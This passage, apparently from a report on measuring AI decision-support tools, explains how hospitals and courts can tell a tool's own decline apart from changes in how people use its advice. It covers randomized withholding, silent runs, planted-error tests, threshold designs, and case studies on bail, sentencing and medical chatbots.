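An alert's timing also affects how people respond to it. A participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and not wanting to deal with an unrelated alert then. Showing the alert later might change that response, but better predictions wouldn't.

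### Trust without checking

People can also start accepting advice without checking it. This may do little harm while the tool is accurate. If the tool is right about 95 of 100 patients, a doctor who accepts all its advice is also right about 95. A doctor who checks the advice, and corrects three of the five mistakes but wrongly overrides two correct answers, is right about 96.

Now suppose a broken data feed lowers the tool to 80 correct answers. If the first doctor still corrects 60% of its mistakes and wrongly overrides two correct answers, she gets 80 + 12 − 2 = 90 right, while her colleague gets 80. The fault lowers her score by 6 and her colleague's by 15. The difference comes from how they use the tool, which had separated their earlier scores by only one correct decision.

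People don't always notice such a decline. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update made it worse. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people learned after each of 30 tasks whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the estimate didn't change at all. When it did change, it moved on average almost as far as Bayes' rule would imply. Biswas and colleagues warn that people who gave the same number again may have changed their minds slightly or rounded their estimates.

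Asking users whether they trust the tool is a poor way to find out whether they still check it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest tracking how often clinicians follow erroneous advice and how long they take to verify it. The first measure is more informative, because a doctor may spend less time checking simply because she has become faster at it. But if clinicians follow erroneous advice more often, the cause could be either less careful checking or lost skill.

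### Updates that break users' expectations

An update can make decisions worse even if it makes the tool more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a readmission model's advice about elderly patients. The developer replaces the 95% accurate model with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting the advice about them when she no longer should.

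One study tested this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective. A player could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect check and break even. Accepting every answer from an AI that was 80% accurate also broke even on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

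An update can make the tool more accurate and still reduce what a player earns. A player who knows exactly where the 80% version fails accepts all its other answers and earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update raises accuracy to 85% but moves all the errors to objects she has learned to trust. If she keeps accepting answers for the same objects as before, she accepts correct answers for 65% of all objects and wrong answers for 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

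In the experiment, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. When the update introduced new kinds of error, players did worse than with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI. They did better when the update only removed old errors. Players could not learn to judge the objects on their own, because the researchers had generated the correct labels at random. A doctor who can assess the patient independently should catch some of the new mistakes, so the loss in a hospital may be smaller.

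Bansal and colleagues measure the risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A hospital can calculate it by running stored cases through both versions. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The AUC rose every time, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Most routine updates add less data, so they would probably score higher. Developers can also penalize new errors during training, which in these tests could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy.

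*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) later examined unannounced updates. Online participants looked for matches for historical portraits using facial recognition software. In each of eight trials, the software randomly used a model from either 2017 or 2021, and participants were not told which. The researchers also asked ten regular users of a Civil War photo identification website to keep diaries while comparing the two models. They found that people had difficulty noticing a change of model, though it could still affect their behavior and performance, and that users formed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

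A hospital can check for this problem by looking separately at the cases where the old and new versions give different answers. If expectations are the cause, performance should fall mainly where the new version makes mistakes that the old one didn't, and it should recover as doctors learn. Doctors who joined after the update should be less affected because they never learned the old pattern.

Telling users about the update may help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which just telling users that a model had changed helped to repair their trust after failures. But more trust would not help the doctor in the readmission example, who needs to know that the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She would not learn this from an announcement that accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%.

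## Which experiments separate the tool from its use?

A hospital's records show what doctors did with a tool's advice, but rarely what they would have done without it. An experiment can show both, because the hospital decides who sees the advice. To explain a decline, the hospital needs to measure the performance of the doctors alone, the tool alone, and the doctors with the tool in each of two periods. The cases also have to be comparable. Random assignment makes them comparable within a period, but the patients may change between periods, so it helps to have the doctors and the tool judge the same set of past cases in both.

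### Providing advice at random

In the simplest experiment, researchers randomize, case by case, whether the decision-maker sees the AI's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, work out what such an experiment can reveal when outcomes are visible for only some cases, which is known as the selective labels problem. In their example, a judge either releases a defendant without a deposit or requires cash bail. Court records later show whether a defendant released without a deposit committed a new crime, but nobody learns what a defendant given cash bail would have done if released without one.

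A decision counts as wrong if the judge releases someone who then commits a new crime, or requires cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. The method rests on three assumptions:

- Single-blinding: the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. This would fail if a judge told people their risk scores and the news changed how they behaved. In a hospital, it would fail if nurses watched flagged patients more closely whatever the doctor decided.
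- Unconfounded assignment: among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether the judge sees the advice is unrelated to the case. Randomization guarantees this.
- Overlap: every kind of case has some chance of coming with the advice and some chance of coming without it.

The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence decisions in others. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group.

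| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a new crime | 140 | 137 |
| Released, committed no new crime | 560 | 583 |
| Cash bail, so no one knows | 300 | 280 |

The advice reduced wrong releases by 3. Nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions, but we can calculate how much their number changed. Because assignment was random, each group contains about the same number, N, of people who would commit no new crime if released. Judges released 560 of these people without advice and 583 with it, so they required bail from N − 560 and N − 583 respectively. The advice therefore prevented 23 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever N is. Total errors fell by 26 per 1,000 cases, although the error rate in each group remains unknown.

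In symbols, let Z = 1 if the judge sees the advice, D = 0 if the judge releases the person, and Y = 1 if the person commits a new crime. Let ℓ be the cost of an unnecessary bail decision relative to a wrong release. The advice changes the expected cost per case by

P(Y=1, D=0 | Z=1) − P(Y=1, D=0 | Z=0) − ℓ × [P(Y=0, D=0 | Z=1) − P(Y=0, D=0 | Z=0)]

With ℓ = 1, this is the change in the error rate. The same calculation works for sepsis if D = 0 means the doctor doesn't treat and Y = 1 means the patient goes into shock.

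One limitation is that a decision counts as right or wrong based only on what would have happened if the person had been released without bail. If someone would commit a crime with or without bail, requiring bail counts as correct even though it doesn't prevent the crime. Similarly, treating a patient counts as correct even if he would go into shock with or without the treatment.

The trial shows less about the tool alone, because the tool never makes the decision. When the tool and the judge agree, they are equally right or wrong. When the tool recommends bail and the judge releases the person, the outcome shows which of them was right, but it doesn't when the tool recommends release and the judge requires bail. The trial can therefore only put upper and lower bounds on the comparison between tool and judge, and these bounds are closer together when this last kind of case is rare.

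### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, scores a person's risk from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, part of an interim dataset with about 40% of the trial's cases. An earlier version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives these counts:

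| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Release | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Release | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they couldn't see it and 24.5% when they could. If seeing it never pushed a judge away from it, judges adopted the tool's answer in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate reliance without asking anyone to decide the same case twice. The share of people required to post cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because the advice led to bail in some cases and release in others.

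The advice did not significantly change the judges' error rate, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. Following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary bail, which is a reason not to blame the judges for ignoring it. The judges alone were preferable to the tool alone if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better.

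The bounds can be wide, as the table's second row shows. It covers 70 people for whom the tool recommended release and an advised judge required bail. The tool was right about all 70 if none of them would have committed a new crime after release, and the judges were right about all 70 if every one of them would have. The difference between the tool's errors and the judges' can therefore vary by 140 in 948 cases, or about 15 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining both groups and using the recorded characteristics of each case.

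They also used the trial to evaluate a tool that no judge had seen, Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the case data and found that it too would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. A hospital could test a planned update on old trial data in the same way.

The trial measured the benefit of advice in a single period, so it can't show a decline. To detect one, the county would have to repeat the trial or keep withholding advice at random in a small share of cases.

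### Silent runs and random withholding

In a silent run, the tool scores live cases but nobody sees its output, so the run measures the tool alone. The output can't help anyone prevent the events it predicts, although doctors still treat patients they are worried about for other reasons. If accuracy in silent runs falls from one year to another, the cause must be the tool, the patients or the way the hospital records outcomes, and can't be that doctors have begun to ignore alerts.

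A hospital can combine a silent run with random withholding by hiding the tool's output in, say, one case in ten while still logging it. The hidden cases show how well the doctors and the tool each perform alone, and the rest show how well they perform together. When every patient's outcome is known, the hidden cases also provide the four shares needed to split a loss between the tool and its use. Korom and colleagues used a similar arrangement in Kenya.

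The screen has to show clearly that the tool is off. Otherwise a doctor may take a missing alert as a sign that the patient is safe, and the cases where the tool's output is hidden won't measure her unassisted judgment.

### Crossing old and new versions

If performance fell after an update, the hospital can bring back the old version for a random half of its cases or doctors. If the update caused the decline, the old version should do better than the new one on today's patients. If the patients have changed, both versions may do badly.

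This experiment can also show whether a worse tool changed how people use it. In the earlier worked example, restoring the old tool would raise assisted accuracy to 0.84 if the doctors kept their new habits and to 0.88 if their old ones returned. Switching versions at random from case to case, without telling the doctors, gives them little chance to adapt, so their accuracy with the old version should be near 0.84. Giving some doctors the old version for several months allows their habits to change. If their accuracy climbs to 0.88, the tool's decline probably caused the change in use as well.

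There is some evidence that people adapt to a tool's quality. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened résumés with either a better AI system or a worse one that was 75% accurate. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse system stayed more alert and got better at working with it. A hospital that installs a more accurate version may therefore gain less than the silent run suggested.

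### Planting mistakes

Planted mistakes test whether people still check what they see. An older test of this kind, used in airport security, measures how well screeners detect threats. Software inserts artificial images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the threat was fake. To measure reliance on an AI adviser, a hospital would instead plant wrong advice, for example by marking a stored case of obvious sepsis as low risk.

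Suppose doctors caught 60% of planted mistakes last year and now catch 35% of equally difficult ones. Testing them without the tool can then show whether they check less carefully or have lost the skill to recognize a mistake.

Mistakes the tool has actually made are more realistic than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 experiment in which 22 physicians read 16 written cases, half of them with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight cases. This gives plenty of data on mistakes, but participants may soon stop trusting a tool that fails half the time. A hospital that wants to measure everyday reliance should keep planted mistakes rare, and will therefore need longer to collect enough responses to them.

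### Periods without the tool

To test doctors' skill, a hospital can switch the tool off for a few weeks or ask them to judge a fixed set of cases without it, then compare their scores with those from before they began using the tool. Colleagues who never used it should take the same tests, since another change, such as a new record system, could slow everyone down.

The length of the period without the tool matters too. A doctor who is used to waiting for an alert may do badly on Monday and be back to normal by Friday, which would mean she had lost a habit rather than a skill.

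### From results to a diagnosis

The table shows how to interpret the three measurements when one cause is at work.

| Tool alone | People alone | People with tool | Likely cause | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Same | Worse | The tool has declined | Replay old cases and bring back the old version |
| Same | Same | Worse | People use the advice less well | Plant wrong advice, and check how often people reject correct advice |
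| Same | Worse | Worse | People have lost skill | Compare them with colleagues who never had the tool |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Cases are harder, or the definition of a correct answer has changed | Have both judge the fixed set of old cases |
| Same | Better | Same or better | People have learned, so the benefit is smaller | None needed |
| Same | Same | Same, but patients do worse | Something goes wrong after the decision | Measure delays in treatment |

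The pattern in the second row could also arise because the tool's mistakes now coincide more often with the doctors' own, which the cases with hidden output would reveal. The pattern in the first row doesn't rule out a change in use, because people may have responded to a worse tool by ignoring its good advice too.

### Biased advice for hospital clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of the AI's advice while keeping the clinicians the same. They gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to Physician's Weekly, clinicians first saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically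 biased one.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw standard predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions. Lost skill can't explain this difference, because the same clinicians saw both kinds of prediction within one survey. The biased predictions caused the fall, but only because clinicians accepted some of them. If they had rejected every bad prediction, their accuracy would have stayed at the baseline.

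Explanations did not prevent the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly showed the biased model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density. Clinicians may not have understood them or may not have looked at them closely.

Since the cases without AI always came first, practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with the baseline. The experiment was also too short for clinicians to learn that a model was unreliable, as they might after months of seeing its mistakes. The 11.3-point loss is therefore an initial effect of a hidden fault, and the long-run loss could be smaller.

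AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by researchers who have run such studies since 2020, also reports that bad AI predictions tend to make experts in several fields perform worse. A 2026 study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, planted faulty explanations instead of faulty advice. In ten cases, clinicians chose a dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw the same dose with an explanation whose parts the researchers had shuffled. The clinicians didn't know that the explanations were wrong. Keeping the recommended dose the same isolates the effect of the explanation.

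Studies that show people AI advice after an unaided answer also need a control group that answers twice without AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions and finally with explanations as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%, but the second increase was not significant. Some of the first increase could have come from looking at the scans again, and a control group would show how much.

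### Good chatbots whose users did no better

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool alone, people using the tool and a comparison group. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the comparison group, whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses per group.

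When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They chose no better than the comparison group and were worse at naming conditions. Most of the comparison group used internet searches or their own knowledge, so its results don't quite measure how people do without any help.

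The conversations show where the information got lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model gave its advice, and at least 34 more were lost afterwards. Part of the early loss came from users who left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

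Users chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, which gave them fewer chances to include a correct one and accounts for some of the loss after they received the advice.

Standalone performance is harder to define for a chatbot than for a sepsis alert, because the user writes the input. An incomplete question lowers the quality of the answer even if the model hasn't changed. A hospital could separate changes in the model from changes in its use by giving the same user messages to the old and new versions.

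The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, so testing only with them would have hidden the problem. Their scores for each scenario also didn't predict how real people did.

The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and its three models are now far behind the best available. Newer models may ask better questions and so reduce the early loss. It is less clear whether people would choose better among the suggestions, and Bean and colleagues say that stronger models might only widen the gap between the model alone and the model with a user.

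The results of newer tests of models alone depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticize a study that reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, because it limited the model to four options and prevented it from asking questions. In their own study, they tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with both exam-style questions and messages like those patients write. A hospital that changed its test format between two years could mistake the effect of the format for drift.

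### How many cases an experiment needs

Detecting a change in benefit takes many more cases than detecting a benefit. Suppose doctors are right about 70% of patients alone and 78% with the tool. A trial with about 470 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that a year later doctors are right about 76% of patients alone and 80% with the tool, so the benefit has halved. To detect that change, a hospital needs about 3,500 patients in each of four groups, or 14,000 in all. The change is half as large as the original benefit, and estimating it requires four uncertain figures instead of two.

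Having the same doctors judge the same stored cases each year would reduce the number of cases needed, provided the doctors don't remember them. A hospital can also start with a more sensitive measure, such as agreement. In Dane County, 1,891 cases were enough to show clearly that advice affected agreement, but any effect on errors was too small to detect.

### The ethics of withholding and planting advice

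Withholding advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the advice helps. If the tool adds 8 correct decisions per 100 patients, hiding it from 5% of 10,000 patients a year means about 40 fewer correct decisions. Withholding could reveal that the tool had begun to do harm, but if advice led to 10 fewer correct decisions per 100 patients, a 5% control group would need about four months to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The hospital would therefore still need daily checks of the data feed.

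A gentler option is to delay the advice until the doctor has recorded her own answer. Every patient still benefits from the tool, although even a short delay can matter in an emergency.

Planting wrong advice about a real patient is much harder to defend, since the doctor might act on it. Stored or fictional cases avoid this danger, but they share a drawback with other artificial tasks. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* that researchers can control such tasks well, but the results may not apply to real work. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, even if they don't know which cases are fictional, and should learn afterwards what they missed.

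### Observation and contact between groups

People may check advice more carefully when they know researchers are watching, which would make their use of the tool look better than it normally is. Telling doctors to expect planted mistakes has the same effect. A long experiment that relies on routine records reduces this problem, because people get used to being observed. Asking people about their own performance doesn't solve the problem. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by the nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

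The tool can also affect decisions made without it. A doctor with the tool may tell a colleague without it what it tends to flag, and a doctor who sees advice in half her cases may apply what she learns to the other half. If this raises unassisted accuracy from 70% to 72%, the measured benefit shrinks from 8 points to 6. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests partly to make such effects less likely.

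Randomizing whole clinics keeps the groups separate but requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The usual method is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 200 patients per clinic and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is about 5. The trial that needed 940 patients would then need about 4,700, or 24 clinics.

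The right unit of randomization also depends on the suspected cause. Randomizing by case may prevent the loss of skill that the hospital wants to measure, because doctors who regularly decide without the tool keep practicing. Finding out whether constant use erodes skill requires some doctors or clinics to use the tool all the time while others go without it for months.

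## What can be learned when no experiment is possible?

A hospital that can't randomize may still find cases in its records where something close to chance determined who got the tool's advice, or whether the advice was right. Researchers call these natural experiments, and drawing conclusions from one requires an assumption in place of random assignment.

| Natural experiment | Comparison | Assumption |
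|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Patients who score just below it and just above it | Only the alert sets the two groups apart |
| Staggered roll-out | Sites that have switched and sites that haven't yet | Without the switch, both would have changed by the same amount |
| Outage | Cases during the outage and shortly before or after | The outage had nothing to do with the cases, and nothing else failed |
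| Known fault | Cases with wrong output and similar cases with correct output | The fault struck regardless of risk and of what people knew about the case |
| Assignment by rota | Cases of stricter and laxer decision-makers | The rota ignores the case, and the decision-makers differ only in strictness |

### Just above and just below the threshold

Suppose the sepsis alert fires at a predicted risk of 30%. Patients who score 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but doctors get an alert only for those at 31%. Any jump in treatment or outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. They fit a curve on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the curves at the threshold.

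In the invented figures below, early treatment halves the risk of septic shock. The first row is the baseline, and each other row changes one thing.

| | Treated early: below, above | Jump in treatment | Shock: below, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20%, 60% | 40 points | 27%, 21% |
| Doctors respond less to the alert | 20%, 40% | 20 points | 27%, 24% |
| Doctors treat more patients without an alert | 40%, 60% | 20 points | 24%, 21% |
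| Tool overestimates the risk | 20%, 60% | 40 points | 18%, 14% |

The jump in treatment measures how strongly doctors respond to the alert. In the second row, the jump is half as large, and the alert's effect on shock has also halved, from 6 points to 3. Dividing the effect on shock by the jump gives 15 points in both years, so the treatment works as well as before and only doctors' response to the alert has weakened.

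A smaller jump can also mean that care has improved. In the third row the jump has also halved, but this is because doctors now treat more patients who trigger no alert. Fewer patients go into shock. A hospital should therefore look at the treatment rates on both sides as well as the gap between them.

Patients just below the threshold provide a partial check on the tool, because no alert has changed their treatment. In the last row, 18% of them go into shock, and doctors treat 20% of them early. If treatment halves the risk, their untreated risk is 0.18 / 0.9 = 20%, while the tool's prediction is still almost 30%. This checks calibration only near the threshold, and it fails if doctors can see the score and act on a score of 29%. Better routine care could also lower the rate.

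The jump also can't show why doctors respond less. They may be tired of alerts, or they may have noticed that the tool has become less accurate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes another possibility, that decision-makers stop responding once they reach their capacity. The jump would then shrink on busy wards even if trust and accuracy stayed the same.

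### Sentencing in Virginia

The best-documented case of a shrinking jump comes from Virginia, which in July 2002 introduced a points-based risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses. Those who scored below a cutoff, originally about the lowest-scoring quarter, were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and received sentences about 23% longer.

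The comparison would fail if the officials who filled in the score sheets had changed scores to move people across the cutoff. Such manipulation usually leaves a pile of scores on one side, but looking for one was unreliable in Virginia because many scores were multiples of three. Stevenson and Doleac instead checked whether defendants' age, race, gender, offense and criminal history jumped at the cutoff, and found no sign of manipulation. A hospital should make the same check, since a nurse who wants to avoid an alert could retake a patient's temperature.

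Stevenson and Doleac then repeated the analysis for successive two-year periods. The jump in sentence length was largest in the first period, fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and was already smaller in the next, 2004 and 2005. In most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-scoring defendants who avoided jail or prison also fell gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

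The scoring formula stayed the same until 2013, so a software update can't explain the early decline. But the state raised the cutoff by three points in July 2004, so the defendants compared in later periods are slightly different. Stevenson and Doleac say the change affected too few people for them to evaluate it. Only about 70% of defendants who seemed eligible received a score, and the jump could also change if courts became more or less selective about whom they scored.

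Judges may have had good reason to lose interest in the tool. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.579 for it, barely better than chance. A more complex model with more data reached only 0.591, so the tool was weak mostly because reoffending is hard to predict among similar defendants. Both figures pool data from 2003 to 2013, so they can't show whether accuracy fell over time. The change in use is fairly clear, but the judges could have been reacting to a tool that was weak from the start, to one that was getting worse, or to the end of the initial training and reminders.

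### When treatment changes the score

Hospital alert tools score each patient many times, which creates a difficulty that a single sentencing score doesn't. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) applied the threshold design to 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The alerts were based on a score from Epic and came with a procedure for clinicians to follow. They were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk that a patient would need a rapid response team, move to intensive care or suffer cardiopulmonary arrest.

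Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score during the stay. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how this choice can bias the result. Consider two patients who would both get much worse by evening without treatment. One just reaches the threshold in the morning, gets treated, and has a lower score in the evening, so his highest score stays just above the threshold. The other just misses the threshold in the morning, gets no treatment, and has a very high score in the evening, so his highest score is no longer near the threshold. Patients who would get much worse without treatment therefore stay in the group just above the threshold but drop out of the group just below it.

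In one of Hait's examples, an alert that lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 4 points appears to raise it by 1. Looking only at patients closer to the threshold doesn't remove this bias. A jump in the number of patients at the threshold can be a sign of it, but not if treatment raises some later scores and lowers others. Using the first score instead solves the problem when early and late treatment work equally well. Hait did not reanalyze the study by Gallo and colleagues and doesn't claim its result is wrong.

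If this bias were the same in both years, it would cancel out when a hospital compared them, but it might change. If nurses start taking readings every hour instead of every four hours, more patients will have later scores that treatment has altered. The alert's apparent effect could then change even though the tool and the doctors' response to it haven't.

### Models and thresholds that adapt

The standard method also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's. This assumption fails if the hospital retrains the tool or moves the threshold in response to results, because earlier patients' results then affect whether later patients get an alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that uses "counterfactual risks", the scores a patient would have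 received under the models and thresholds in force at other times.

1. Score every patient with each version of the model, and measure each score's distance from the threshold of that time. A patient with a 12% risk is 2 points above an early threshold of 10% and 3 points below a later one of 15%.
2. Summarize each patient's list of scores in a few numbers. This is usually possible because most updates are small or rare.
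3. Use those numbers to model outcomes separately for patients who were assigned the treatment and patients who weren't.
4. Average the difference between the two predictions over patients whose scores under the current model are close to the current threshold.

The remedy works only if patients with similar lists of scores have similar expected outcomes under the same treatment, and if the hospital can reconstruct those scores, which requires keeping every old version of the model and threshold.

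Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method on five simulated programs to prevent heart disease. In one, the clinic could refer only 30% of patients, so it adjusted the threshold after every 100 patients, raising it from 10% to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true effect of 24.7. The method was less precise when the model itself changed. In a simulation with regular recalibration, it estimated an effect of 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0, although the confidence interval included the true value.

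Over 2,000 repetitions, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives, including simply comparing treated with untreated patients. The ordinary threshold method wasn't among the four, so the simulations don't show how much the remedy improves its accuracy. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues also warn that updating too early or too often makes a tool fit random noise, and recommend waiting for enough data and limiting the size of each update.

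The method estimates the effect of assigning a treatment, whether or not the patient gets it, and assumes that this effect stays the same over time for patients with the same characteristics. If doctors gradually stop acting on alerts, that assumption is false, and pooling all the patients mixes the doctors' old habits with their new ones. To diagnose a decline, a hospital would have to analyze early and late patients separately and compare the results, which requires many more patients near the threshold.

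### Staggered roll-outs

Large organizations often introduce a tool or an update at different sites on different dates. Suppose the share of correct decisions falls from 80% to 74% at hospitals that have received an update, and from 79% to 77% at those still waiting for it. If both groups would otherwise have changed equally, an assumption called parallel trends, the update caused the extra 4-point drop. The assumption is more plausible if the two groups changed similarly over several years before the update, but this can't prove it. It would fail if, for instance, the hospitals that volunteered to go first were also short of staff that year.

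The 4-point loss includes every effect of the update, such as new errors and lost trust. A replay test of both versions would show how much of the loss came from the tool itself.

Virginia introduced its score statewide on one date, so Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for it with those who weren't, before and after that date. The two groups had followed similar trends in earlier years. They found no detectable change in the overall incarceration rate or in sentence length for eligible nonviolent offenders, and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges had become more lenient toward low scorers and harsher toward high scorers, although the policy recommended only leniency. Because judges also treated the absence of a recommendation as a sign of danger, the jump at the cutoff doesn't measure how much leniency the recommendation added.

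The results were disappointing partly because judges pursued goals the score didn't account for. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous adult incarcerations. But judges often see youth as a reason for mercy. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. It would be a mistake to count these decisions as disuse unless preventing crime were the only purpose of a sentence.

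Kentucky's experience with bail was similar. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points after the state made risk assessment mandatory if judges had always followed the associated recommendations. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something else could also have changed the rate, but it is hard to see how that could have hidden most of a 37-point rise. Stevenson and Doleac cite Stevenson's separate study of Kentucky among research that found racial disparities grew after courts adopted risk assessment, mainly because some regions used it more than others.

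### Outages

If a server failure takes the sepsis alert offline for two days, doctors have to decide without it. Comparing those days with the days around them gives an estimate of the tool's benefit. The hospital can also run the cases from the outage through the tool afterwards to see how it would have performed alone. An outage can therefore provide the same three measurements as randomly hiding the tool's output.

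An outage of the tool can show how doctors do without it, but only if its timing is accidental. The University of Michigan Hospital's decision to switch off its sepsis alert in April 2020 would not qualify, because spurious alerts prompted it. An outage that also takes down laboratory results would make doctors look worse without the tool than they are. Even an outage that avoids both problems usually covers few patients, and it has to be compared with another outage to show a decline. If doctors do worse in this year's outage than in last year's, they may have lost skill, or they may have been caught unprepared.

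### A fault in a child-welfare score

When a tool gives wrong output for some cases, investigators can see whether people follow that output. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home was 18 or higher, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, which made some scores wrong.

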